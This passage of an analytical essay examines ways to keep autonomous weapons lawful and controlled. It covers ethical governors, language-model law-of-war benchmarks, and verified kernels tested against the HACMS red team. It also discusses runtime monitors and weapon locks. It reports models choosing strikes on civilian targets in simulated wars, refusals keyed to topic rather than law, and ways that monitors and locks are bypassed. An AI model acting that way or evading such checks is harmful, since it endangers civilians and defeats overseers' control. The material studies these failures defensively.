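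MinAI should rarely make things worse, because it can only remove attacks from the set that people have already ordered. If it misses a red cross, the result is the same as with a weapon that has no such check, and if it detects one that is not there, the force loses a lawful attack. It could make things worse if people come to rely on it. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators' moral skills may decline when they leave hard decisions to more complex machines, and a targeting officer who expects the missile to detect any hospital might also check the map less carefully.

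*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes a related tool that leaves the refusal to people. Athena AI, an Australian system, identifies people and objects that a force may not target and points them out to the operator. The paper's main example is a strike on a vehicle driving through a town. The people and buildings near the likely point of impact change constantly, so an assessment that was right when the commander approved the strike may soon be wrong. This is a good argument for also putting a check on the weapon, which can reassess the target area later than any human can.

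### Three limits, from easy to hard

Whether a component of either kind can enforce a limit depends mostly on the limit. Suppose the port's rules forbid any missile to land inside the harbour wall. A programmer can store the wall as a list of coordinates and have the software test whether the predicted point of impact falls inside it. If the missile may land up to 15 metres off target, the software can move the boundary outwards by 15 metres. The position data may be wrong, but two lawyers given the same map and coordinates would agree on what the rule means and how it applies.

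A rule against firing on a boat that displays a red cross is short, but the emblem can be hard to recognise at an angle, in rain or half hidden by a tarpaulin. The recognition software produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the weapon aborts. A lower cut-off protects more hospitals but also prevents more lawful attacks. Legal protection also doesn't depend only on the emblem. A hospital without one is still protected, and a hospital from which fighters are shooting can lose its protection after a warning. Surrender is harder to recognise than the emblem, because a man raising his hands to surrender may look much like a man waving to a friend.

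Proportionality is the hardest of the three rules. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

Suppose that the armed group keeps weapons in a boathouse. Intelligence gives a 10% chance that six civilians are inside and a 90% chance that nobody is. If a strike would kill everyone there:

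expected civilian deaths = (0.10 × 6) + (0.90 × 0) = 0.6

A governor that permits any action with less than one expected death would allow this strike, but that result depends heavily on the 10% estimate. The expected number of deaths reaches one when the probability is 1/6, or about 17%, so the governor would block the strike if an analyst guessed 20%. Intelligence about who is inside a building is seldom precise enough to distinguish 10% from 20%.

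Even if the 10% estimate were exactly right, the threshold would not determine whether the harm was excessive. A 10% chance of killing six people is very hard to justify if the boathouse contains one broken rifle, but a much greater risk might be lawful if it contains a bomb that the group will use that evening against a ferry carrying sixty people. If that risk were 30%, the expected number of deaths would be 1.8, and the governor would block a strike that many lawyers might accept.

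Risks with the same average can also differ in ways that people may care about. A 60% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing sixty both give 0.6 expected deaths. The law also requires feasible precautions, so if the drone could watch the boathouse door for ten minutes to see whether anyone was inside, the attacker should normally do that first.

A designer can let the threshold rise with the importance of the target, as Arkin's table does. This handles the broken rifle case, but it moves the judgement to whoever writes the table and rates the target. A fixed number may be more useful as a policy than as a legal test. For instance, the port could require that any strike with more than 0.5 expected deaths go to a senior commander. The software would refer the strike, and a person would still decide whether the harm was excessive.

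### Has anyone managed to code the law?

Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023. They concluded that attempts to translate rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed because of the complexity, and that no practical method could reproduce the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises a broader form of this objection, warning that a system may technically follow its orders and still behave in ways that people would consider wrong.

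Some models assume that the hard part is already solved. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) presents a method for weighting ethical considerations in a simulated weapon's decisions, but its example assumes that the weapon's sensors already supply reliable scores for proportionality. The weighting is manageable mathematics once those scores are available, but Cools and Maathuis found that the problem of producing them is unsolved.

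Formal logic has worked better in civilian uses. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys work on self-driving cars. Researchers have translated German and international traffic rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and timing, such as "if the light is red, the car must stop before the junction." Some of these systems also rank the rules, so that a car that cannot obey all of them breaks the least important one.

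*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a simpler language for robots in places such as hospitals and restaurants. Each rule has the form "if, then, unless", and may include a delay or a deadline. A rule for the port might read:

IF a boat passes the outer buoy THEN warn it by loudspeaker, UNLESS it shows a distress signal, IN WHICH CASE send the patrol launch.

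Languages like these handle exceptions, priorities and deadlines well, and these make up much of any set of rules of engagement. They work when each term corresponds to something the machine can detect, such as a red light or the distance to the car in front. A programmer could write "unless the harm is excessive", but "excessive" would still have no definition.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the most ambitious recent plan, would apply this approach to armed forces. Each autonomous system would run its rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent as executable clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. Software would apply the clauses before the system acted, and hardware would enforce them on physical machines. The worked example is a search and rescue drone in a fictional exercise. The proposal leaves lethal weapons, where proportionality matters most, to a later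 paper.

Arkin's general reply to this objection is that the machine should be compared with soldiers, not with a perfect judge. The reply has some force, because a commander's estimate of military advantage is rough too. But a commander can notice something nobody thought to list, such as a row of small shoes outside the boathouse door. A fair comparison would test people and governors on the same cases, and none of these works reports one.

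### Language models and the law of war

Language models may avoid the problem of definitions. They can apply a rule written in ordinary words to a description of a scene and explain the result, so nobody has to translate a word like "excessive" into logic. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how well they do this.

Models refuse most reliably when a request is obviously unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that openly sought violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused over 98%. These results are encouraging for cases where a hostile user openly asks for something unlawful. An operator on a real mission is more likely to ask for the best way to stop a convoy, and the model has to detect the legal problem itself,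 such as a hospital beside the road.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked at what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. In each simulated air conflict, six copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ran from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The possible targets included airbases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

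- **Llama 3.1** struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, with an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation.
- **GPT-4o** did so in about a third, with an average of 1.50.
- **Gemini 2.5** did so in about a sixth, with an average of 0.90.

Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions per simulation, so strikes on civilian targets were a small part of what the models did. The menu also offered a refugee camp as a target, which no lawful targeting list would. But a governor has to stop terrible choices even when they are rare, because a low average rate doesn't lessen the harm to the people in the camp when a strike happens.

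Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated number of civilian deaths, based on similar attacks in the past. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This increase is a problem for Arkin's argument, because the simulation did not subject the models to exhaustion or the loss of friends. The models may have learned the pattern from human accounts of escalating wars, but the experiment did not test this.

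*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations that involved human shields, cultural sites or military targets beside protected buildings. Military law experts wrote checklists for lawful conduct, and three language models used them to score the answers. The table shows, for each model, the share of relevant legal limits it mentioned, the share of legal tests its recommendations passed, and how often it declined to answer.

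| Model | Legal limits identified | Lawful recommendations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
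| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19% and restricted weapons 11%. The strongest models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified more legal limits also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to notice a limit.

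The small models matter because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the software it carries. To fit a model into a small computer, engineers often compress it by storing its numbers with less precision. The heaviest compression Li and colleagues tried cut Llama 3.2 3B's score from 31.0% to 7.5%. The uncompressed small models also took about half a minute to answer on a gaming laptop, during which a boat travelling at 40 knots would cover about 600 metres.

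Refusals were a poor sign of legal understanding. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one based on a conflict in the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. A governor that blocked attacks this way would be responding to the subject rather than the law.

The scores deserve some caution because the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, although the experts' checklists limited their discretion. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models would probably score higher. They also found that explicit step-by-step reasoning helped prevent accidental violations. But even the best result in the table was an unlawful recommendation in about one legal test in twelve, too many for a component whose approval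 would release a weapon.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes its rules from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. It tests 21 models with 519 prompts and likewise reports substantial variation in how well they follow the rules. If a force used a language model as a governor, its choice of which model to buy would therefore be a legal decision.

### ASIMOV: measuring how a machine behaves

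Tests of written answers cover only part of the problem, since a drone's conduct also depends on what its cameras detect and how it flies. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme to measure all of these, called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software companies CoVar and Kitware, and the University of New South Wales. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme.

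ASIMOV aims to produce numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. CoVar, for example, represents each situation and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, which Duality, a simulation company, can turn into virtual scenes. The programme does not build weapons or governors. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

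DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. This is reasonable if the commander is lawful, but a machine under an unlawful commander could score well on obedience only by scoring badly on ethics. A useful benchmark would therefore have to report obedience and ethics separately.

DARPA's pages describe the programme's aims but not its findings. The most detailed results that seem to come from it are in *REBAR*, by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026). The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV. However, several of the researchers work for Kitware or Duality, and Duality AI (2025) announced that the two companies were partners in the programme.

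REBAR starts from the five principles that an autonomous system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues broke these down into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone identified a particular vehicle. They then tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment and marked it as a target. They ran 215 versions of the mission, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the equipment was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

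The drone recognised military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with civilians nearby, even in the easy versions, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The result fits Wood's (2026) point in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a weapon can find and hit vehicles capably and reliably without ever taking civilians into account. Wood adds that a weapon that strikes less reliably because it is more restrained may be more ethical.

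The failure is not very surprising, because none of the conditions Diller and colleagues list for the drone to engage a target, such as a confident detection from several angles, concerns bystanders. The test therefore shows that a benchmark can detect a lack of restraint, but not whether a drone with an ethical governor would have passed.

REBAR's score can also mislead a buyer who looks at it alone, because it can rise when a system performs worse. A system earns the difficulty rating of each check it passes, and its overall score for a run is the lowest of those ratings. In a worked example, a system passes three checks rated 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%.

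The difficulty rating also partly reflects visibility. In the published example for spotting vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, which determine how hard it is to see a truck but not how hard it is to decide whether to attack it. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot measure a system's physical resistance to tampering, so a high score would be little help in predicting what happens after an armed group captures the drone.

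### Edited rules and false emblems

A governor gives no protection against an owner who deletes its rules. In Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, changing one line of code was enough to defeat it. Arkin's requirement for two key-holders would make it harder for one corrupt officer to remove a law-of-war rule, but a gang that has captured the drone can try to replace the software along with the locks.

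Galliott and Scholz reply that anyone who disables MinAI to cause a humanitarian disaster commits a crime, and must already have ignored the legal status of the target. This is true, but the threat of prosecution will not deter a group that is planning the crime anyway. A better reply is that many weapons belong to forces that want to obey the law and sometimes fail, and a governor could prevent some of those failures. On this reading, the governor mainly protects against mistakes by rightful users. Its value against hostile users depends on how hard its rules are to change, and improving the rules does not make them harder to change.

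An attacker may also exploit the rules without changing them. The armed group could paint a red cross on an attack boat and send it towards the fuel berth, and a MinAI missile fired at it would abort. Galliott and Scholz note that the law already forbids this kind of deception and that a false emblem attracts attention. A force could ask the Red Cross whether the boat was its own, and add it to a list of suspicious sites if it was not.

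The design also responds only to *unexpected* protected objects. If headquarters has already examined the boat and decided the emblem is false, it can order the attack with the emblem noted in advance, and the missile will not abort. The weapon would log the decision for later review.

This exception solves one problem but can be abused. A commander who wanted to destroy a real hospital boat, or an intruder with access to the targeting system, could also record the boat's emblem as expected, and the missile would then strike it. Requiring confirmation from a second officer would make both abuses harder, but it would take time that the port may not have when a boat is already close to the fuel berth.

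## The security-engineering view: rely on a small verified part that does not learn

An ethical governor cannot restrain someone who can edit its rules. Security engineers address this weakness by identifying the part of a machine that must work for a limit to hold, making that part small enough to prove correct, and putting it where no other software on the machine can alter it. The limit then holds even if everything else goes wrong, including the parts that learn.

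Security engineers keep the learned part out of the guarantee because nobody can check it fully. A neural network is a long list of numbers set by training, and an engineer can read them all without knowing what the network will do with an unfamiliar scene. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) therefore treats a trained controller as a black box, which people can judge only by its inputs and outputs. Testing cannot cover all the inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and a port drone's camera has far more dots, in colour. Mathematicians can prove some properties of some networks, but "never fire on a rescue boat" is a poor candidate for proof because nobody can define exactly which pictures show a rescue boat.

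Ordinary software is easier to reason about, provided the program is small. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines of code. At that rate, an operating system of 20 million lines has 20,000 to 60,000 faults, and a program of 10,000 lines has 10 to 30. A proof can rule out the faults in the small program, but the work of proving grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification (the exact statement of what the program should do).

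### How a kernel keeps programs apart

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the memory and the processor, so an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine. A microkernel contains only the functions that cannot safely go anywhere else. The best-known verified microkernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code. In July 2009, its developers in Sydney completed the first proof that the code does what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step. According to Heiser, proving 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

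A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token that identifies one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel keeps the tokens, so a program cannot forge one. On a port drone, the network that recognises boats might hold tokens for reading the camera and for sending messages to the navigation program, but none for the weapon release.

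Later proofs showed that these tokens confine a program. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains, no program can gain authority or change data beyond what the designers' access policy allows. With stricter settings, it also cannot obtain another program's data without permission. If the armed group took over the boat-recognition network completely, it could send the navigation program false reports about boats, but it could not reach the weapon release or read the drone's secret keys. The proofs hold whatever is inside the confined program, so they suit a component that nobody can check.

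### HACMS: attacking a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes three 18-month phases. Researchers first developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A hired team of professional attackers, the Red Team, tested both aircraft at the start and after each phase.

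*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team broke into the original quadcopter in several ways, including by hijacking its unencrypted radio link. The attackers broke into the original helicopter in less than an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Each aircraft had a flight computer, which moved the controls, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and sent the flight computer commands about where to go. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into two partitions. One partition held the security-critical programs, including one that checked every command before it went to the flight computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on an ordinary Linux operating system that was expected to have faults.

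The engineers did not have to rewrite all the software. On the helicopter, they first placed the old mission software, unchanged, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 could confine. This added no security by itself. They then split the software between several virtual machines, allowed only limited communication between them, and rewrote the critical pieces in a safer programming language. The quadcopter needed more work. Its team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

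The Red Team had advantages that the armed group at the port lacked. Its members had the source code and design documents, attended design meetings, and had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. When they failed, the researchers gave them root access (full control) inside the camera partition. They could run any program they wrote there, but they did not get out of the partition or disrupt the aircraft.

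In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight over Arizona, with people on board. One attack used an infected device in a maintenance USB socket to try to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. Another used rogue camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and take it into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. In a separate demonstration, attackers took complete control of the original quadcopter in the air, while the rebuilt one resisted the same attacks and finished its mission.

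This is much stronger evidence than a design that nobody has attacked could provide. But DARPA overstates the result when it describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the kernel's proofs and the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. Most of the tool that assembled the software had no proof either, and the helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system. The Red Team was more careful in its own report, calling the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack".

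### From test aircraft to products

At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to steal the quadcopter, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. In *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) report that in a later Army test on a light off-road vehicle, even an intruder already inside the system could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. They write as advocates (Mills advises DARPA's director on behalf of the Army), and they repeat, without explaining its basis, a DARPA estimate that such methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities.

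By 2026 seL4 was running in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. The US Air Force is applying DARPA's tools to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) gives that project about 24 months from June 2025, so its results are due in 2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes smaller planned projects of 18 months, in which a Red Team would assess each system before and after the work. Those comparisons should show whether the HACMS result holds for systems that researchers did not choose as demonstrations.

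The proofs have spread to more kinds of hardware. The share of platforms with Arm processors on which seL4 is verified rose from 13% to 90% in one year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by several of the kernel's original verifiers, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. Two months earlier it had proved the correctness of a version for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and unimportant programs share a processor. This version can cap each program's processor time, which matters on a drone with a neural network because the network could otherwise keep the processor too busy to run a safety check. So far the mixed-criticality proof covers only RISC-V processors, and none of the proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once.

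The seL4 software is easier to find than people with the expertise to use it. Heiser acknowledges that most successful products came from teams that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several of their graduates. New operating systems built on the kernel are making it easier to use, and Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI is quickly lowering the barrier to using it too. Regulation may add demand, because the drafters of a European standard for operating systems, which will support the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, have accepted formal verification as one way to reduce security risks.

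### Runtime monitors

HACMS confined a camera program that did not need to steer. A port drone's navigation program must steer because it chooses routes, and a kernel that lets it steer will also let it steer over the town. Isolation therefore has to be combined with a component that checks the learned program's proposed actions.

A runtime monitor is a simple, checked component that watches a complex one and takes over when the complex one is about to break a safety rule. Hobbs and Li call this run time assurance, and in 2023 they considered it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. The complex part can be a neural network or a human pilot. The monitor's inner workings must be open to inspection, and on a shared computer a kernel such as seL4 can stop the complex part from changing the monitor.

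The classic design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple backup controller that engineers have checked, and a switch. Several times a second, the switch tests whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if it took over at the next opportunity. If so, the capable controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the backup takes over, because waiting until the machine broke a safety rule would be too late.

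Suppose a port drone must not cross a line at the edge of the town. It is flying straight at the line at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor and the rotors together need 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the drone keeps its speed. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

= (20 × 0.5) + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The monitor must therefore order the backup controller to brake when the drone is 50 m from the line. At 40 m/s the distance would be 180 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the drone's position may be wrong by 5 m, the monitor must add 5 m to the distance.

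An engineer can prove that this rule works without analyzing the neural network. While the drone has more than its stopping distance left, it can still stop in time, whatever the network does next. Once the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance, the network no longer has control. The proof covers a few lines of arithmetic and a checked braking routine, so it stays valid if someone retrains the network or an attacker replaces it.

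A **shield** replaces individual unsafe actions but leaves the learned controller in control. The controller proposes an action, and the shield checks it against the set of actions that are safe in the current situation. The shield allows a safe action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe alternative, ideally the closest available. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the controller learns without trying dangerous actions in the real world. Computing the safe set is the difficult part because it requires a model of how the machine and its surroundings can behave.

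For continuous motion, engineers often write the safe set as a barrier condition. Let *h* be the drone's spare distance, which is its distance from the line minus its stopping distance. The rule is:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and α(h) is an allowance that grows with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The drone may use up its spare distance quickly while it has plenty, more slowly as it runs short, and not at all when none is left.

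One possible allowance is α(h) = 0.5h, with *h* in metres. At 100 m from the line and a steady 20 m/s, the spare distance is 50 m and is shrinking by 20 m every second. The sum is −20 + 25 = 5, so the drone may continue. At 80 m the spare distance is 30 m and the sum is −20 + 15 = −5, so the monitor has to slow the drone, at that moment by at least about 1.1 m/s². With this allowance, intervention begins gently at 90 m, whereas the simple switch does nothing until 50 m and then brakes hard. A steeper allowance would let the learned controller run without intervention for longer, but the corrections would be rougher.

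Engineers can also check a drone's mission before take-off. Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, use a program that searches for any arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones, within stated bounds, that would make the mission break its rules. If it finds one, the designers get a concrete example of the failure. If there is none, the mission follows its rules in every arrangement within those bounds, but the result does not cover obstacles outside them, such as a new crane.

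### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor of this kind, in service on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 it had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

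Making the system acceptable took more than three decades of research. Its designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main purpose last. The system waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with a deliberate low pass. It always performs the same manoeuvre, so pilots know what to expect. In one study of pilots' trust, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off.

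Auto GCAS's record is the best evidence that a simple monitor can overrule a much more sophisticated controller and be welcome. But the system involves no machine learning. The controller it overrules is a human pilot, and a pilot who has blacked out is not trying to defeat it. Its rule is also unusually easy to accept, because preventing a crash into the ground rarely interferes with a mission. A monitor that stops a drone at the edge of a town will sometimes frustrate a commander who has a reason to send it further.

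### Commands, updates, start-up and permissions

The monitor and the kernel limit what a subverted program can do. Other defences make subversion harder, and each works mainly against one of the routes described earlier.

Command authentication protects a drone against false orders sent by an attacker. The ground station uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the drone ignores any message whose code does not match. A counter in each message lets the drone reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. On the HACMS aircraft, only the component that made this check could pass commands from the radio to the flight computer, so malicious camera software could not bypass the check. An attacker can still jam the radio, so the drone needs a fixed behaviour for when the link fails, such as flying home.

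Authentication can also give different operators different powers. The Little Bird used a NATO standard under which some ground stations may set a new route and others may only use the camera. Cofer and colleagues used a proof tool to check that the helicopter's design did not let it act on orders a station was not authorised to give. At the port, the operator's key could authorise flying, and a separate key held at headquarters could authorise firing.

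None of this helps if the attacker has a valid key. Cofer and colleagues wrote that in that case "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate military user may do. HACMS therefore protected the operator's control of the machine but placed no legal or ethical limit on the operator.

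Signed updates make it harder to corrupt the drone's software. The manufacturer uses a private key to compute a signature from the new software, and the drone checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Changing a single character of the update makes the check fail. The drone should also refuse versions older than the one it has, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine old version with a known fault. Because a signature confirms only who issued the update, someone still has to decide which retrained models are good enough to sign.

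Secure start-up protects the software while the drone is switched off. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proofs about seL4 apply only after the start-up code has loaded the kernel correctly, and they do not cover about 1,200 lines of that code. An attacker who could change what the drone loads could therefore bypass the kernel's protections. With secure start-up, permanent code in the processor checks the signature of the first program before running it. That program checks the next, and so on until the kernel and the monitor are running. If a thief puts altered software on a captured drone's memory card, the drone will not start, although a thief with the skill to replace the processor can get round this.

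Designers should also give each component only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. This stops a corrupted component from corrupting others, though it does not keep intruders out. It matters even more for machines that operate close to an enemy. The engineering firm DornerWorks is putting seL4 on the Throwbot, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into buildings, because people inside can capture it and take it apart.

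None of these defences prevents deception, because a forged position signal reaches the drone through a receiver that is allowed to report positions.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers the rule as written, under the stated assumptions. If a damaged rotor reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the drone needs 60 m to stop and ends up 10 m over the line, even though its monitor worked exactly as proved. The seL4 proofs likewise assume that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it, and they do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

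Such gaps have caused real faults. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation disclosed, in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a critical flaw that let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. Verified versions had the flaw too, because the proof assumed that the operations that manage the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, were correct. The flaw was hard to exploit, since a program needed several permissions that the usual tools for building on seL4 do not grant. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and in *seL4 News* the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems fixed in that release. A list of assumptions is therefore useful mainly because it gives auditors a few hundred or a few thousand lines to examine closely instead of millions.

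A system can also remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as its proof requires, as Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, points out in the 2026 summit abstracts. Separating a neural network from the weapon does not improve the network's judgement either.

The more serious objection for lawful conduct is that few legal duties can be expressed as limits on position, speed or permission. Compliance with rules about surrender and proportionality is as hard to prove as it is to code, because those rules cannot be stated exactly. A force that relied on this view alone could have a drone that obeys its boundaries perfectly but still shoots the wrong people.

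Defenders of the view can reply that a few simple limits still bound the damage, whatever caused the failure. Suppose a port drone carries a missile with a range of 8 km. Without a monitor, whoever controls the drone can hit anything within a circle of about 200 km². A monitor that allows only impact points inside a patrol zone of 2 km by 3 km reduces this to 6 km², or 3% of the circle. The monitor has to check the missile's predicted impact point, because a missile can cross a boundary that confines only the drone. If the monitor also requires a fresh permission signed with headquarters' key, the operator's stolen account is not enough to fire. The armed group would have to trick headquarters into approving a strike on, say, a fishing boat within the zone. That could still kill people, but a strike on the town would need a different and harder attack.

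The reply works only if the limits are firm, even when they prevent the drone from defending the port. An armed boat could fire on the port from 100 metres outside the zone, and the drone would be unable to respond. Headquarters would then want an override. If the designers provide one, the boundary is only as secure as the override key, and the armed group will know to steal it.

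## The access view: keep hostile users from obtaining or operating the system

Someone with a stolen override key or a captured drone can defeat limits written in software, so the access view aims to keep hostile users from obtaining or operating the system. If an armed group can neither obtain a working port drone nor log in to one, the quality of the drone's rules matters much less. Access controls also avoid a hard problem in machine ethics, defining excessive harm, because they only need to distinguish permitted users from everyone else reliably. However, they do not stop a permitted user from giving an unlawful order.

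### Permissive action links

The classic lock of this kind is the permissive action link, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons on NATO airfields in Europe, some of them loaded on allied aircraft. By one account, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found planes ready for take-off with foreign pilots in the cockpit, and the only sign of US control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), covered American as well as allied forces, so the locks also guarded against a rogue American officer.

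The earliest links were combination locks with three digits. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each hold half the code, and electronic models used six-digit and later twelve-digit codes. Some models disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If such a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

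The designers worried more about a thief who bypassed the lock, as a car thief bypasses the ignition switch. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. On later models, trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the weapons plant reassembles it.

The locks also depended on the cooperation of the US armed forces, which resisted them for a long time. The forces eventually accepted them because, in a crisis, they could spread locked weapons over more sites without losing control of them. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no lock. At missile silos inside the United States, the secret unlock code was reportedly 00000000.

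Most of the conditions that made these locks work on nuclear weapons don't hold for drones and software. A state owns a limited number of nuclear weapons, and soldiers guard and count every one, so a lock has to hold only until they recover a stolen weapon. Armies expect to lose drones, and shops sell civilian ones to anyone, so a hostile user can spend months trying to break the lock on a drone that nobody is looking for.

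Tamper response is also weaker on a drone than on a warhead. A thief cannot buy the parts to repair a warhead that has disabled itself, but if a drone's computer wipes itself, he can replace it for a few hundred dollars and keep the airframe, motors and explosive.

Software is even harder to secure, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A limit on wrong codes does not help once he has the encrypted data on his own computer, where nothing counts his guesses. At 1,000 guesses a second, he could try all million six-digit codes in about 17 minutes. A long random key would stop him, but only if the drone does not also store it.

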